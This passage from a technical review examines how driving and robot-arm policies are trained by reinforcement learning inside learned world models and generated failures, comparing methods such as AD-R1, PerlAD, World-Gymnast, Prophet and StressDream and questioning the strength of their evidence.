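4. During reinforcement learning, the program samples library paths close to the policy's current plan. The world model predicts what follows each one, the reward model grades the predictions, and the update favours paths that beat the group's average.

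On version 2 of NAVSIM, the overall score rose from 85.1 to 87.7 and the no-collision score from 97.1 to 98.0. On version 1, the no-collision score barely changed (97.9 to 98.0).

Yang and colleagues restrict the library because world models trained on near-expert driving hallucinate when a path strays far from it. The restriction excludes some emergency manoeuvres. For example, if the human kept driving at 50 km/h, the recorded path covers about 56 m in four seconds. A car that brakes hard at 8 m/s² stops after 12 m, which is 44 m short of the human, so it fails the 10 m test. The policy can therefore practise emergency stops mainly in scenes where the human also slowed down.

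None of the ablations removes the dangerous paths. Two other ways of sampling paths lowered the score to 86.6 and 87.0, which Yang and colleagues attribute to jerky movements that make the world model hallucinate more. A more useful control would train the policy directly on NAVSIM's grades, without the world model. Similar rules graded the training paths and the final test, so part of the gain may come from learning those rules. *BranchDrive* (2026) points out that bad decisions in such a system are also hard to trace, because errors in the imagined future and in the reward can combine.

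In *PerlAD*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a driving policy on recorded camera frames instead of generated images. For each frame, the policy chooses one of 13 target speeds. A formula for vehicle motion calculates the car's movement over the next two seconds, while a network predicts how other road users respond to the car's plan. Hitting a vehicle reduces the reward by 30 points, and hitting a pedestrian reduces it by 50. *PerlAD* calls the network a world model, although the network predicts paths instead of observations. Steering comes from imitation, so reinforcement learning mainly affects speed.

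PerlAD scored 78.7 on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a driving benchmark in CARLA, compared with 71.4 for Raw2Drive, an earlier method that interacts with the simulator while it learns. The ablations used ten routes. When the reward measured only closeness to the recorded drive, the agent had 0.83 collisions per 100 m, and adding the collision penalty cut this to 0.41. In a separate comparison, replacing recorded traffic with the network's reactive traffic cut the collision rate from 0.20 to 0.09, but the agent drove only four of the ten routes without fault with either kind of traffic.

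The reactive traffic may give way too readily. Gao and colleagues tested it in 200 constructed cases in which the agent's car suddenly braked or pulled out. Other road users hit the agent's car in 70 cases, compared with 147 and 166 for two alternatives. They count fewer collisions as better, but a model in which everybody always gives way would do best on this test. The training also uses only the most probable future for each road user, so a reckless manoeuvre appears only if the network rates it most probable. They acknowledge that the network does not explicitly model extreme adversarial behaviour.

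*CRAFT* (2026) makes a similar assumption through a rule that other cars briefly continue as they were and then brake, whereas CAT's attacker never gives way. An agent trained only with traffic that yields may take too many risks, and one trained only against attackers may become too cautious.

### Counterfactual drives that end badly

A generated driving video can look convincing and still show the wrong outcome. Many driving world models can generate video of an unusual manoeuvre, and their developers often present such videos as evidence of counterfactual prediction. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists Vista, Drive-WM and a commercial simulator from Waymo among the examples. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested models on scenes recorded just before real accidents, and Vista was among those that often left out the crash.

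In *AD-R1*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found the same optimism bias in models that predict occupancy, meaning which small cubes of space around the car are filled, and by what. Given a path towards a pedestrian, such a model might leave the pedestrian out of its prediction. The team therefore trained an "impartial" world model on failures as well as safe driving.

1. They take a safe scene from nuScenes, a public data set of city driving, and choose a target: a point just off the road, a fixed obstacle, or the expected position of another road user.
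2. They bend the car's path towards the target. At step $k$ of $K$, the new position is
$$p_{t+k} = (1-\gamma_k)\,p^{\text{inertial}}_{t+k} + \gamma_k\,p^{\text{intercept}}_{t+k}, \qquad \gamma_k = (k/K)^2,$$
where the first position continues the car's previous motion and the second lies on a straight line to the target. Halfway through, the target has a weight of only a quarter, so the car drifts into danger instead of turning sharply.
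3. They shift the recorded occupancy to match the new path. Everything else in the scene stays where it was in the recording.
4. They train the world model on a mixture in which 80% of the samples are real and 20% are synthetic failures. An extra penalty applies if the predicted car departs from the path it was given, so the model can't avoid a crash by swerving.
5. An existing driving policy proposes a group of paths, the model predicts the occupancy for each, and a formula subtracts points for overlaps and for leaving the road. The policy then learns from the comparison within the group.

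The third step produces overlapping shapes, without vehicle damage or reactions from other drivers. The model can learn from these that obstacles stay in place when a car heads towards them, which is enough to recognise contact. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* trains a model on 6,194 clips of real crashes, and its output can include deformed vehicles and a shaking camera. The paper uses this model to choose between plans rather than to train a policy.

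Yan and colleagues ran the ablation that the DreamerAD experiments lack. Their starting policy, DiffusionDrive, scored 88.1 on NAVSIM. Reinforcement learning in an ordinary world model lowered this to 85.3. Adding synthetic failures to the world model's training data raised the score to 89.1, and adding all the other changes raised it to 89.8. Model exploitation could explain the fall to 85.3, because if obstacles vanish in the world model, the policy can earn progress by driving through them without a penalty.

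The size of the benefit is less certain. The supplement to *AD-R1* (2026) reports a score of 88.2 with 10% synthetic failures and 87.4 with 50%, so only the chosen mixture clearly beat the original policy. The collision rate fell from 1.8% to 1.6%, and the paper does not report how much results varied between training runs.

A second policy, ReCogDrive, improved from 86.5 to 91.9 with AD-R1. Its developers had already reached 90.8 by reinforcement learning with an external simulator, so at least 4.3 of the 5.4 points were achievable without a learned world model.

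### Reconstructed streets and failures chosen by rule

Some systems that look like world models are 3D reconstructions. Gaussian splatting represents a street as many coloured, partly transparent blobs. A program fits the blobs to recorded images and can then draw the street from new viewpoints. The simulator moves the vehicles using ordinary equations. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs reinforcement learning in such a reconstruction.

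Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use the HUGSIM driving simulator to generate counterfactual drives by rotating, stretching and jittering an existing planner's paths and simulating the results. One network learns to correct the planner's path from collision-free drives only. Another learns from all the drives, including collisions, to predict the reward over the next 1.25 seconds. During driving, the first network proposes 20 corrected paths and the second picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

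Lin and colleagues found that the reconstruction's images stay realistic only up to about 0.6 m to the side of the recorded path, far less than a lane change, so it can't show every bad choice. But optimism bias can't make an obstacle vanish from the reconstruction, because no network predicts whether the obstacle will still be there.

NegWAM, the system in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), contains a network that predicts video and actions together, but its failures come from a library of about 16,000 paths rather than from a reconstruction or an imagined rollout. For each scene, a program finds paths that are on average 0.3 to 1 m from the human driver's path and score zero under NAVSIM's rules. Training pushes the planner's output away from these paths and teaches the network to rank the human's path above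 them.

On a difficult part of NAVSIM, the planner scored 37.7 before the extra training, 38.2 after extra training without the failures, and 40.4 after the same amount of training with them. The failures therefore account for most of the gain, and rules were enough to find them.

### Fewer collisions, or better lane discipline

An agent's overall score can rise even if it doesn't avoid more collisions. The table therefore shows the two faults separately for the three methods with NAVSIM results for both. Higher scores are better throughout.

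| Method and test | No collision | Staying on the road |
|---|---|---|
| AD-R1 with DiffusionDrive | 98.2 → 98.5 | 96.2 → 97.5 |
| AD-R1 with ReCogDrive | 98.1 → 98.7 | 94.7 → 97.8 |
| DreamerAD, version 1 | 97.9 → 98.0 | 95.1 → 97.2 |
| DreamerAD, version 2 | 97.1 → 98.0 | 95.7 → 97.2 |
| NegWAM, standard scenes | 98.4 → 98.1 | 96.7 → 98.4 |
| NegWAM, difficult scenes | 96.8 → 96.6 | 88.7 → 94.4 |
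| NegWAM, simulated continuations of the difficult scenes | 79.5 → 79.2 | 75.8 → 78.0 |

In every row, staying on the road improved more than avoiding collisions. Most of the collision scores were already close to 98, which left little room for improvement. That doesn't explain the last row, where the collision score had plenty of room to improve but fell slightly. A likely reason is that the edge of a road doesn't move, while avoiding a car requires predicting what its driver will do. NegWAM's failures come from traffic that replays a recording, so they contain no examples of drivers responding to the agent.

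### Hazards of a type absent from training

None of these studies deliberately removed a type of hazard from training and then tested the agent on it. The table shows how close each came.

| Method | Hazards in training | Hardest test | New type of hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | Another car steers into the agent | Attacks from the same generator in new scenes | No |
| DreamerAD | Faulty paths close to the human's | New NAVSIM scenes | No type held out |
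| PerlAD | Wrong speeds in predicted traffic | Hazards hidden from view, in a separate benchmark | Unclear |
| AD-R1 | Leaving the road, hitting fixed or moving objects | New NAVSIM scenes | No type held out |
| Lin and colleagues | The planner's own deviations in recorded traffic | Ten scenes with added aggressive cars | Partly |
| NegWAM | Faulty paths close to the human's | HUGSIM, up to its "extreme" level | Partly |

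AD-R1 would be the easiest to test strictly, because its synthetic failures already come in labelled groups. One could train the world model only on road departures and collisions with fixed obstacles, then check whether it predicts collisions with moving cars. Yan and colleagues built a benchmark of 450 failures for their world model, but it appears to use the same synthesis method as the training data, so it tests the model on new scenes, not new types of failure.

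PerlAD averaged 86.8 on the hidden-hazard benchmark, compared with 78.0 for the next best system. The benchmark's four situations include a sudden brake and a left turn. Emergency braking is also one of the skills Bench2Drive covers, so some of these hazards may have been familiar.

The aggressive cars in Lin and colleagues' test are more clearly new to the planner, because the training drives contained only recorded traffic. With UniAD as the base planner, adaptation raised the share of the route completed from 11.4% to 95.1%. A serious collision ends the drive, so this suggests that the adapted planner avoided many of them. However, the no-collision score barely changed (76.2 to 76.8), and with another planner it fell from 80.9 to 72.0. Lin and colleagues explain that errors in the reconstruction cause false collisions, which makes the score hard to interpret. In a version without the path-correcting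 network, removing the predicted penalty for collisions made almost no difference in ordinary scenes but cut route completion to 57.7% in scenes with aggressive cars. This is some evidence that practice with one cause of collisions helps with another, though it comes from only ten scenes and a simulator with no learned dynamics.

By contrast, NegWAM's gain came entirely from easy scenes. Tested in HUGSIM without further training, it had an overall driving score of 30.6, compared with 27.2 for DriveWAM, a similar planner that had not learned from failures. NegWAM scored 81.7 in the easy scenes, where DriveWAM scored 64.0, but it scored lower than DriveWAM in the hard scenes (14.2 against 16.1) and the extreme ones (10.8 against 12.6).

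## Physical robots trained by trial and error inside a video model

Researchers who train robot arms inside video models usually let the failures come from the policy's own attempts, whereas most of the driving methods add hazards that a program constructs. The policy attempts a task many times in the model and gets some attempts wrong, so it trains on the failures it tends to produce, such as missed grasps and dropped objects. Success rates on physical robots have often risen by 20 percentage points or more, but it's hard to tell how much of this gain comes from training on failures.

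### How World-Gymnast trains a policy

Sharma and colleagues used their method, World-Gymnast, to further train OpenVLA-OFT. This VLA policy had already learned by imitation from BridgeData V2, a large set of recordings of a small robot arm.

1. A camera image and an instruction, such as "put carrot on plate", define a task. The images came from 17 tabletop tasks, with 80% of them for training and 20% held out.
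2. The policy makes eight imagined attempts from each image, choosing five movements at a time for up to 40 steps. Extra randomness in the choice of movements makes the attempts differ.
3. GPT-4o judges each attempt from every third frame. The prompt warns that the video may contain artefacts.
4. The program scores each attempt relative to its group and applies that score to every action in the attempt, with a limit on how far one update can change the policy.

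If the robot grasps a carrot well and then drops it, the update discourages both the grasp and the drop. This evens out over many groups of attempts, because good grasps also appear in the successful ones. A more lasting limitation is that the score covers only the task, so a robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the plate can still get full credit.

The method also depends on how often the policy fails, because the program discards any group of eight attempts that all succeed or all fail. A policy that fails half the time produces both outcomes in 99% of groups, but one that fails once in a thousand attempts does so in fewer than 1%. Trial and error in a world model is therefore a good way to correct common mistakes but an inefficient way to find rare ones.

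A policy that never succeeds has the same problem. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes similar training in a world model that predicts touch as well as images. The stronger of two policies raised its average success rate over four real tasks from 59.1% to 70.8%. The weaker one rose from 11.2% to 19.1%, but stayed at zero on two of the tasks.

### Results on four real tasks

Sharma and colleagues tested their policies on AutoEval, a public facility that runs and scores robot trials automatically. They repeated each ten-trial test five times. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

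| Task | Imitation | Imitation with added imagined successes | Reinforcement learning in a hand-built simulator | Reinforcement learning in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 30 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4 | 10 | 32 | 72 |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8 | 17 | 40 | 78 |

The gains over imitation on the two eggplant tasks are far too large to be explained by chance in the trials. The 18-point gain in opening the drawer is less certain, at about 1.8 standard errors. The paper's error bars don't include variation between training runs.

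None of the four test tasks was in the world-model training, so they test how well the reinforcement learning generalises. But five of the 17 training tasks involved an eggplant, and none involved a drawer. The policy improved most where it could move a familiar object to a new place, and least where it had practised with neither the object nor the movement. The imitation data also came from the same kind of robot and similar scenes.

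The hand-built simulator was SIMPLER, which imitates the BridgeData set-up. The policy trained in the world model did better on three tasks, although the SIMPLER policy had practised on digital copies of all four test scenes. The SIMPLER policy did better at closing the drawer, but that 12-point difference is only 1.3 standard errors.

The two policies differed in more than whether their simulator was learned or hand-built. The SIMPLER policy trained on seven tasks instead of 17, and with a different reward. At the start, it almost never completed any task in SIMPLER except closing the drawer, so whole groups of attempts received the same reward and gave it nothing to learn from. Sharma and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for steps such as grasping and lifting the object. Closing the drawer was also the only task on which the SIMPLER policy did better, so a weak reward signal may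 explain part of its poor performance on the others. Training in both simulators on the same tasks with the same judge would give a fairer comparison.

The column for added imagined successes comes closest to isolating the effect of learning from failures. Sharma and colleagues ran the imitation policy in the world model for as many steps as the reinforcement learning used, kept only the attempts that a judge marked as successful, and trained the policy to imitate these along with the original recordings. This helped slightly on the eggplant tasks and not at all on the drawers. So the same amount of imagined experience was not enough without learning from failures or updating the policy between attempts. The experiment can't separate these two factors, because all the imagined successes came from the original policy, while reinforcement learning kept collecting new attempts from the policy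 as it improved.

### Distractors, new instructions and a new scene

To make training more varied, Sharma and colleagues used an image editor to place irrelevant objects on the table in 10% of the episodes. In a separate run, they added four new instructions for existing scenes, such as putting the corn in the red cup. In another, they added five tasks from BridgeData. They scored the policies on the held-out images of the original tasks.

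| Training | Success inside the world model |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 58% |
| World-Gymnast | 74% |
| With distractor objects | 78% |
| With new instructions | 81% |
| With five more tasks | 81% |

All of these attempts took place inside the world model, and a vision-language model judged them, so model exploitation could explain some of the gains. The gain from distractors is only about one standard error, and the gain from new instructions is about two.

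The table covers only the original tasks without distractors, so it doesn't quite measure what the names suggest either. Sharma and colleagues also tried held-out images with distractors and describe the policy trained on them as the most robust, but they support this with example videos instead of success rates. The policy trained on new instructions did better on the old ones, but this doesn't show that it can follow an instruction it has never practised.

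They used the physical robot to test whether a policy could adapt to a new scene. They ran reinforcement learning in the world model, starting from the first camera image and instruction of each AutoEval task, with no recordings of the robot acting in that scene. Success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, though a perfect score in 50 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Performance on other tasks generally got worse.

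In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected about 100 real attempts per task, including any failures, and retrained the world model on them. A policy trained in the updated model closed the drawer in 95% of trials, no more often than a policy that had practised from a single image.

### Prophet and failures missing from the fine-tuning data

Simulated failures are useful for training only if the world model predicts them correctly. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* that their world model, Prophet, could do this even though it was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, from BridgeData. They had first trained the two-billion-parameter model on recordings from many robots. When the policy's movements were wrong, Prophet generated videos in which the gripper stopped short of the object or drifted away after touching it.

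This suggests that a model can combine what it has learned about movement and contact to predict failures absent from the fine-tuning data. But the evidence consists of selected examples, with no count of how often the predicted failure matched the real outcome. The model had also probably been trained on many missed grasps before fine-tuning, because its earlier data included uncurated recordings of people moving robots around freely.

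Zhang and colleagues tested the method with a different robot arm on four tasks: picking up a bottle, placing a cube in a bowl, pulling a tissue from a box and putting a bowl on a plate. They fine-tuned Prophet on recordings of these tasks, then trained three policies of different sizes for 100 updates per task, starting from 20 images. Each policy made 60 real attempts at each task before and after this training.

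| Policy | Imitation | After training in Prophet |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter (0.5 billion parameters) | 35.8% | 60.4% |
| π0.5 (3 billion) | 52.1% | 82.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (7 billion) | 35.4% | 62.9% |

Success rose by 10 to 40 points in all 12 combinations of policy and task. This is stronger evidence than a large gain on one or two tasks, but the policies were tested on tasks they had practised, with the objects on a grid that covered the same table. It doesn't show that the policies can handle new objects or rooms.

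In one task, a policy did go beyond its demonstrations. The gripper approached the bowl from the left in every recording of the task. The imitation policy rarely tried the right side, but when such an attempt succeeded in the world model, the update made it more likely. After training, the policy consistently approached from the right, and this worked on the real robot. The world model had therefore predicted the grasp well enough for the policy to learn it, even though the recordings of that task didn't include it.

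The people who recorded the demonstrations Prophet learned from sometimes moved an object by hand partway through, and Prophet sometimes predicts similar adjustments. Zhang and colleagues present this as a sign of fidelity to the data, but it could be a problem for a policy in training, because an object that moves into place by itself can turn a bad attempt into a success.

The judge can fail too, as Zhang and colleagues found in a hand-built simulator, where they knew the true outcomes but used a learned judge to reward the policy. True success rose from about 55% to 70% in the first 300 or so updates and then declined, while the judge labelled more and more failures as successes. More training helped only while most of the attempts labelled as successes were real ones.

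Training in a hand-built simulator works better than training in a learned one when the policy is also tested in the hand-built simulator. On the LIBERO benchmark of simulated robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues raised a policy's success rate from 79.9% to 90.1% by training it in LIBERO's own simulator, and to 84.5% by training it in Prophet, a learned simulator. The Prophet run had 100 updates and the LIBERO run had up to 500, so prediction errors don't explain the whole gap. Neither simulator exactly matches the conditions a real robot faces, and a learned one may do better with soft objects such as tissues.

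Prophet can also focus training on a policy's failures without anyone specifying what they are. In a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate, Zhang and colleagues started each new round of training from scenes where the policy had earned little reward. Success rose from 29.2% to 43.0%, then 45.8%, then 54.2%. They did not run the same number of rounds from randomly chosen scenes, so the gain could come from the choice of scenes or from more training.

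### World-VLA-Loop and near-failures

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, were more doubtful about learning failures from successes. They found that existing video models were biased towards success, often showing a successful grasp when a small error should have made the gripper miss. They therefore built a data set of successes and attempts that almost work ("near-successes"). They trained a world model on 35,000 simulated examples and adapted it to each new task with about 50 successes and 50 failures. The model predicts the reward as well as the images, so it needs no separate judge.

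The researchers tested the world model by giving it recorded actions and checking whether its video ended in the correct outcome. On a real task, it was right in 90% of cases, compared with 54% for a version adapted without the near-successes. On two simulated tasks, it was right in 92% and 90% of cases, compared with 60% and 66% for the other version. If about half of the test cases were failures, a model that always predicted success would score about 50%, so the version without near-successes may have done little better than that. But that version also had less data to learn from, and giving it an equal number of extra successes would have made the comparison fairer.

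In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 62,000 simulated grasps with altered positions, angles and timing. The model became better at reconstructing videos of real failures, even though its failure data came only from simulation. They found that the model learned from failed grasps how objects respond to contact, and from successful ones that an object stays in a closed gripper.

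Liu, Bai and colleagues also updated the world model as the policy changed. A policy that has learned to avoid its old mistakes makes new ones, which the original recordings may not cover. After the first round of reinforcement learning, for instance, the policy moved in front of a cube it was supposed to push, because the model mispredicted what would follow. They ran the new policy on the robot, added its successes and failures to the data, and retrained the world model and then the policy.

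| Real task | Imitation | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the cup | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push the cube | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

The second round restarted from the imitation policy, so its advantage doesn't come from practice accumulated over both rounds. Better predictions from the video model are a plausible explanation. But each success rate is based on 30 trials, and the increase from 36.7% to 50.0% is only four more successes. With the two tasks combined, the improvement over imitation is about 3.8 standard errors, while the improvement from the first round to the second is only 1.5. The successes among the new real attempts may also have improved the policy through ordinary imitation, a possibility the experiment did not test.

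### More scenes in a hand-written simulator

In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of scenes while keeping the training budget fixed. A language model turns a task description into a layout, and a second system generates the 3D objects and background. A hand-written physics simulator computes all movement, so the generator is not a world model in the sense of predicting what follows an action. Generating a scene took about 47 minutes, and 85% of the scenes were usable without manual correction.

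Researchers trained a policy to pick up an object and place it on another. They varied the number of training scenes, up to 50, and ran the training three times for each number, using a different set of scenes each time. They then tested the policy in 50 scenes it had not seen.

| Number of training scenes | Success in training scenes | Success in unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% |
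| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% |

The original imitation policy succeeded in 9.6% of attempts in unseen scenes. Training in one scene added 43.6 percentage points, and increasing this to 50 scenes added another 24.7. Most of the improvement therefore came from training in a single scene, although object positions, camera angles and lighting varied within it.

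Success in the training scenes fell because the same number of attempts was spread over more scenes. Choi and colleagues suspect that this is also why the benefit levelled off after 25 scenes, and that with more attempts it might keep growing beyond that point.

The generated test scenes came from the same source as the training scenes, which could exaggerate the benefit. But success also rose, from 42.7% to 63.3%, in 25 scenes with objects from a different generator. In those scenes, a policy trained on three hand-designed scenes scored 38.4%, compared with 50.0% for policies trained on three generated ones.

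On a physical robot, a policy trained by reinforcement learning in 100 generated scenes succeeded in 75% of 120 trials, while the imitation policy succeeded in 21.7% of another 120. The trials included a screwdriver, which was absent from the reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning policy moved it successfully in five of ten attempts and the imitation policy in none. Choi and colleagues did not run the single-scene policy on the robot, so we don't know how much of the improvement there came from the variety of scenes.

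These gains are at least as large as those from training in video models, even though the simulator's physics involved no learned predictions. The robots and tasks differ too much to rank the methods. Still, a large improvement on a real robot is not in itself evidence that the policy learned about failures from a world model.

### Practice in failing, more scenes or more training

Unlike the imitation policy, the policy trained by reinforcement learning in each of these studies has learned from its own failures. It has also had more updates and has often practised in more situations. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, recommends replacing one component at a time to find out which one produces a gain.

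In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the world model's optimism bias by adding recordings of a policy's successes and failures to the demonstrations used to train it. They also trained a second network to detect differences between the model's predictions and recordings of the same actions, and adjusted the model to reduce these differences. In simulation, the adjusted model ranked a successful sequence of actions above a failed one 85% of the time, compared with 71% before. On four real tasks, reinforcement learning in the unadjusted model raised the success rate by 8 percentage points over imitation, and using the adjusted model added another 12. Accurate prediction of outcomes clearly matters, but the adjusted model may have been better at predicting successes as well as failures, so the improvement may not come from better prediction of failures alone.

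It's harder to remove the failures themselves because World-Gymnast's scoring can't work without them. One could instead ignore the negative scores and train only on the successful attempts, still drawing new attempts from the current policy. If this worked as well as the full method, the policy would not need to learn directly from its failures, and the benefit would come from finding and repeating successes.

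World-VLA-Loop offers another way to test this. Liu, Bai and colleagues showed that including near-successes in the world model's training data improves its predictions, but they did not train a policy in the version without near-successes. A follow-up experiment could train one policy in each version, with equal amounts of data, the same starting images and the same number of updates. Comparing the two policies on a real robot would show how much it helps to practise in a model that predicts the consequences of mistakes more accurately.

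## Robot and video-model studies that generate a chosen failure

A policy that practises by trial and error in a video model meets only the failures its own attempts produce, so a designer who wants it to practise with a particular accident, such as a robot spilling coffee beans, needs a way to make the model generate that accident. Three methods do this. StressDream (Seo et al., 2026) searches for a future in which a described event happens. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei et al., 2026) introduces Dream2Fix, which alters a successful demonstration so that it fails. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) copies the motion from a recorded failure into a new scene.

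Seo and colleagues use generated failures to decide which demonstrations a robot should imitate, Li and colleagues use them to teach a model to suggest corrections, and Santhosh and colleagues use them to train a failure detector. The results show whether world models can produce useful failures on request. But none of the three studies trains a policy by reinforcement learning on the failures it generates, so they are only indirect evidence on whether an agent could learn to avoid unseen failures by practising in generated ones.

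### Steering the starting noise

If a robot drops an open bag from high above a table, the contents may or may not spill, and a diffusion model can generate a video of either outcome. Finding a rare outcome by drawing the starting noise at random could take a very large number of videos, and the driving model Vista takes one to two minutes to generate each one. StressDream instead draws the noise once and adjusts it towards the chosen failure.

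1. The world model generates a video from random noise.
2. A vision-language model receives the video and a question, such as whether the coffee beans have spilled. The score is $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each answer.
3. The program calculates which small change to the video would raise the score fastest, and changes the noise in that direction.
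4. It repeats this 10 times for robot videos or 20 times for driving videos and keeps the video with the highest score.

In the third step, Seo and colleagues apply the change calculated for the finished video directly to the noise, because tracing the noise's effect exactly through all 50 steps of the diffusion process would need too much memory for the driving model. On the smaller robot model, where they could compare the two methods, this shortcut raised the score and the exact calculation didn't, possibly because of rounding errors. Even with the shortcut, one driving search takes about 30 minutes.

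A search like this can also raise the score by changing the noise to values from which the model generates nonsense. The noise for one driving video is a list of 921,600 numbers, each drawn from a standard bell curve. The length of such a list (the square root of the sum of squares) is almost always within 3 of $\sqrt{921{,}600} = 960$. A list of zeros has the highest probability density, yet no random draw comes near it. Similarly, all heads is the most likely single sequence from 1,000 tosses of a coin that favours heads, but in practice it never occurs. The model has learned to turn only typical lists into video, so from other lists it may generate people who blur or turn into vehicles.

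*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) had already proposed a penalty that keeps the noise typical. StressDream penalises noise that has the wrong overall length, correlations between its numbers, or an uneven mix of coarse and fine patterns. But typical noise doesn't guarantee a typical result. *MIRA* (2025), a paper on image generation, states as a proposition that two noise vectors can be close even when the images they produce are not, and recommends constraining the images directly.

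Seo and colleagues also checked whether the generated failures were possible, using a toy problem with known rules. A car moves at constant speed near a circular danger zone, and its steering command is reversed at random in 20% of time steps. They ran each of 5,000 test cases up to 10,000 times under the true rules to find out whether the car could enter the zone, then looked for the same failures in a world model. StressDream found most of the possible failures and rarely produced impossible ones. Ten random samples per case produced few false alarms but missed more failures. Without the penalties, the search predicted many failures that could not happen. Its generated images also strayed further from the training data, scoring 697 on a measure of that distance, compared with 172 with the penalties and 167 for ordinary samples.

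The toy test measures only whether a failure is possible, so a manoeuvre that fails once in 10,000 runs gets the same label as one that fails half the time. This fits the stated aim of choosing the action whose worst plausible outcome is least bad, but an agent that practised only in steered rollouts would encounter rare accidents routinely and could become far too cautious. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes a related danger, in which an implausible imagined disturbance makes even a robust action look unsafe.

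### A collision that steering could not produce

Steering can only find futures that the model is able to generate. Seo and colleagues tested this limit with car crashes, using Vista, a model that predicts 2.5 seconds of front-camera video from an image and a planned path. They compared the original Vista, which had not been trained on collisions, with a version trained further on three sets of driving recordings, including a collection of dashcam crashes.

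The test used 200 recordings of imminent collisions. Both models started from an image taken shortly before the crash, and the search steered both towards a collision with another vehicle. A separate evaluation model scored how well each video matched that description. The original model scored lower with steering than the retrained model did with random sampling and no steering. In the example shown, the original model made the other vehicle disappear as the car reached it, while the retrained model generated the crash.

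Half an hour of searching for a crash did not stop vehicles from vanishing here, the same error that Yan and colleagues found in models that predict occupancy. For failure training, probably the most important result of the three studies is that describing a crash was no substitute for training on crashes.

The extra training included ordinary driving as well as crashes, so the retrained model may also have become better at dashcam video in general. Training a third version on the same recordings without the crashes would separate this general improvement from the effect of the crashes. The search also ends close to the noise it started from, so it could miss a collision that the original model would generate from very different noise.

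In the robot experiments, the search produced a spill from an open bag of coffee beans, but not from a closed bag or an open bag of sticky sweets. This is desirable, since spills are unlikely in the latter two cases. However, when the search finds no spill, it is impossible to tell from the output alone whether the model has correctly ruled one out or has never learned about spills. *Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models*, a summary of related research at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore treats chance in the outcome and unreliable predictions as separate problems. StressDream addresses the first, while another method detects when the world model's predictions are unreliable so that the robot can avoid those situations.

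### Which demonstrations to imitate

Seo and colleagues used a physical robot arm to study six tasks in which small differences in movement decide the outcome, such as putting a knife in a light bowl without tipping the bowl over. They first tested whether steering helps to recognise failures. They recorded 100 failed attempts, gave the world model the first image and the movements from each, and had people judge whether the generated video showed a failure. Steering raised the share of failures detected from 54% to 94%.

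High recall alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that always predicted failure would score 100%. StressDream also flagged some attempts that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that these aren't necessarily false alarms, since a careless movement can succeed by luck, and many of the flagged attempts looked risky to them. They may be right, and repeating the flagged movements on the robot, say, 20 times each, would show how often they fail.

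They then used the flags to train a policy. Each task had 40 successful demonstrations, and for each one they steered the world model towards failure. Demonstrations that still succeeded kept a weight of 1 in the imitation training, and those that turned into failures got 0.1. A VLA policy trained with these weights succeeded in 71% of trials, compared with 39% for the same policy trained with equal weights. With 20 trials per task, that gap is far too large to come from chance in the trials, although another training run could give a different figure.

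The robot in this experiment never practised on failures, real or imagined. It learned by imitating human demonstrations, with less weight on moments when people took a risk but did not fail. The comparison also doesn't show how much steering contributed, because the 39% policy did not use the world model at all. One control would base the weights on unsteered videos, which already revealed about half of the failures in the detection test and so might have produced part of the gain. Another would reduce the weight of the same number of demonstrations at random.

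### Spoiling a successful demonstration

Dream2Fix asks less of the world model's sense of chance, because it changes the robot's movements so that a failure becomes the likely outcome. Li and colleagues start from a real recording of a successful task and find the moment when the gripper opens or closes. Around that moment they make one of four changes:

- the gripper closes too late
- it closes too weakly
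- it stays open
- the arm is off to one side when it reaches the object.

Ctrl-World, the robot video model that Seo and colleagues also used, generates the resulting video. Because the program made the change itself, it can write the correction automatically. If it shifted the arm two steps to the right, the correction is two steps to the left. Each failure video therefore comes with a correction, which recordings of real failures rarely do. The researchers produced more than 120,000 such pairs and trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to identify the failure and the correction from a video.

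The headline result is that the accuracy of the corrections reached 81.3%, compared with 19.7% for GPT-4o, the best of the models without this training. That test used generated videos from the same source as the training data. On 100 recordings from a physical robot, the trained model scored 47.2%. This is still well above the 18.3% of the same model before training, and that increase is the better evidence that generated failures taught it something about real ones. (The score gives partial credit, so 47.2% doesn't mean that nearly half of the corrections were completely right.)

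Li and colleagues then had the robot carry out the corrections, in 50 runs for each source of failures.

| Source of the failures | Recovery with the trained model | Recovery with Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded real failures | 46% | 36% |
| New failures of OpenVLA, a robot policy | 40% | 30% |

The advantage over Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model not trained on these failures, is five more recoveries out of 50 in each row. With the rows combined, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be chance. There is also no figure for a robot that simply tries again. That sometimes works without any diagnosis, so some of the 46% would probably have recovered anyway.

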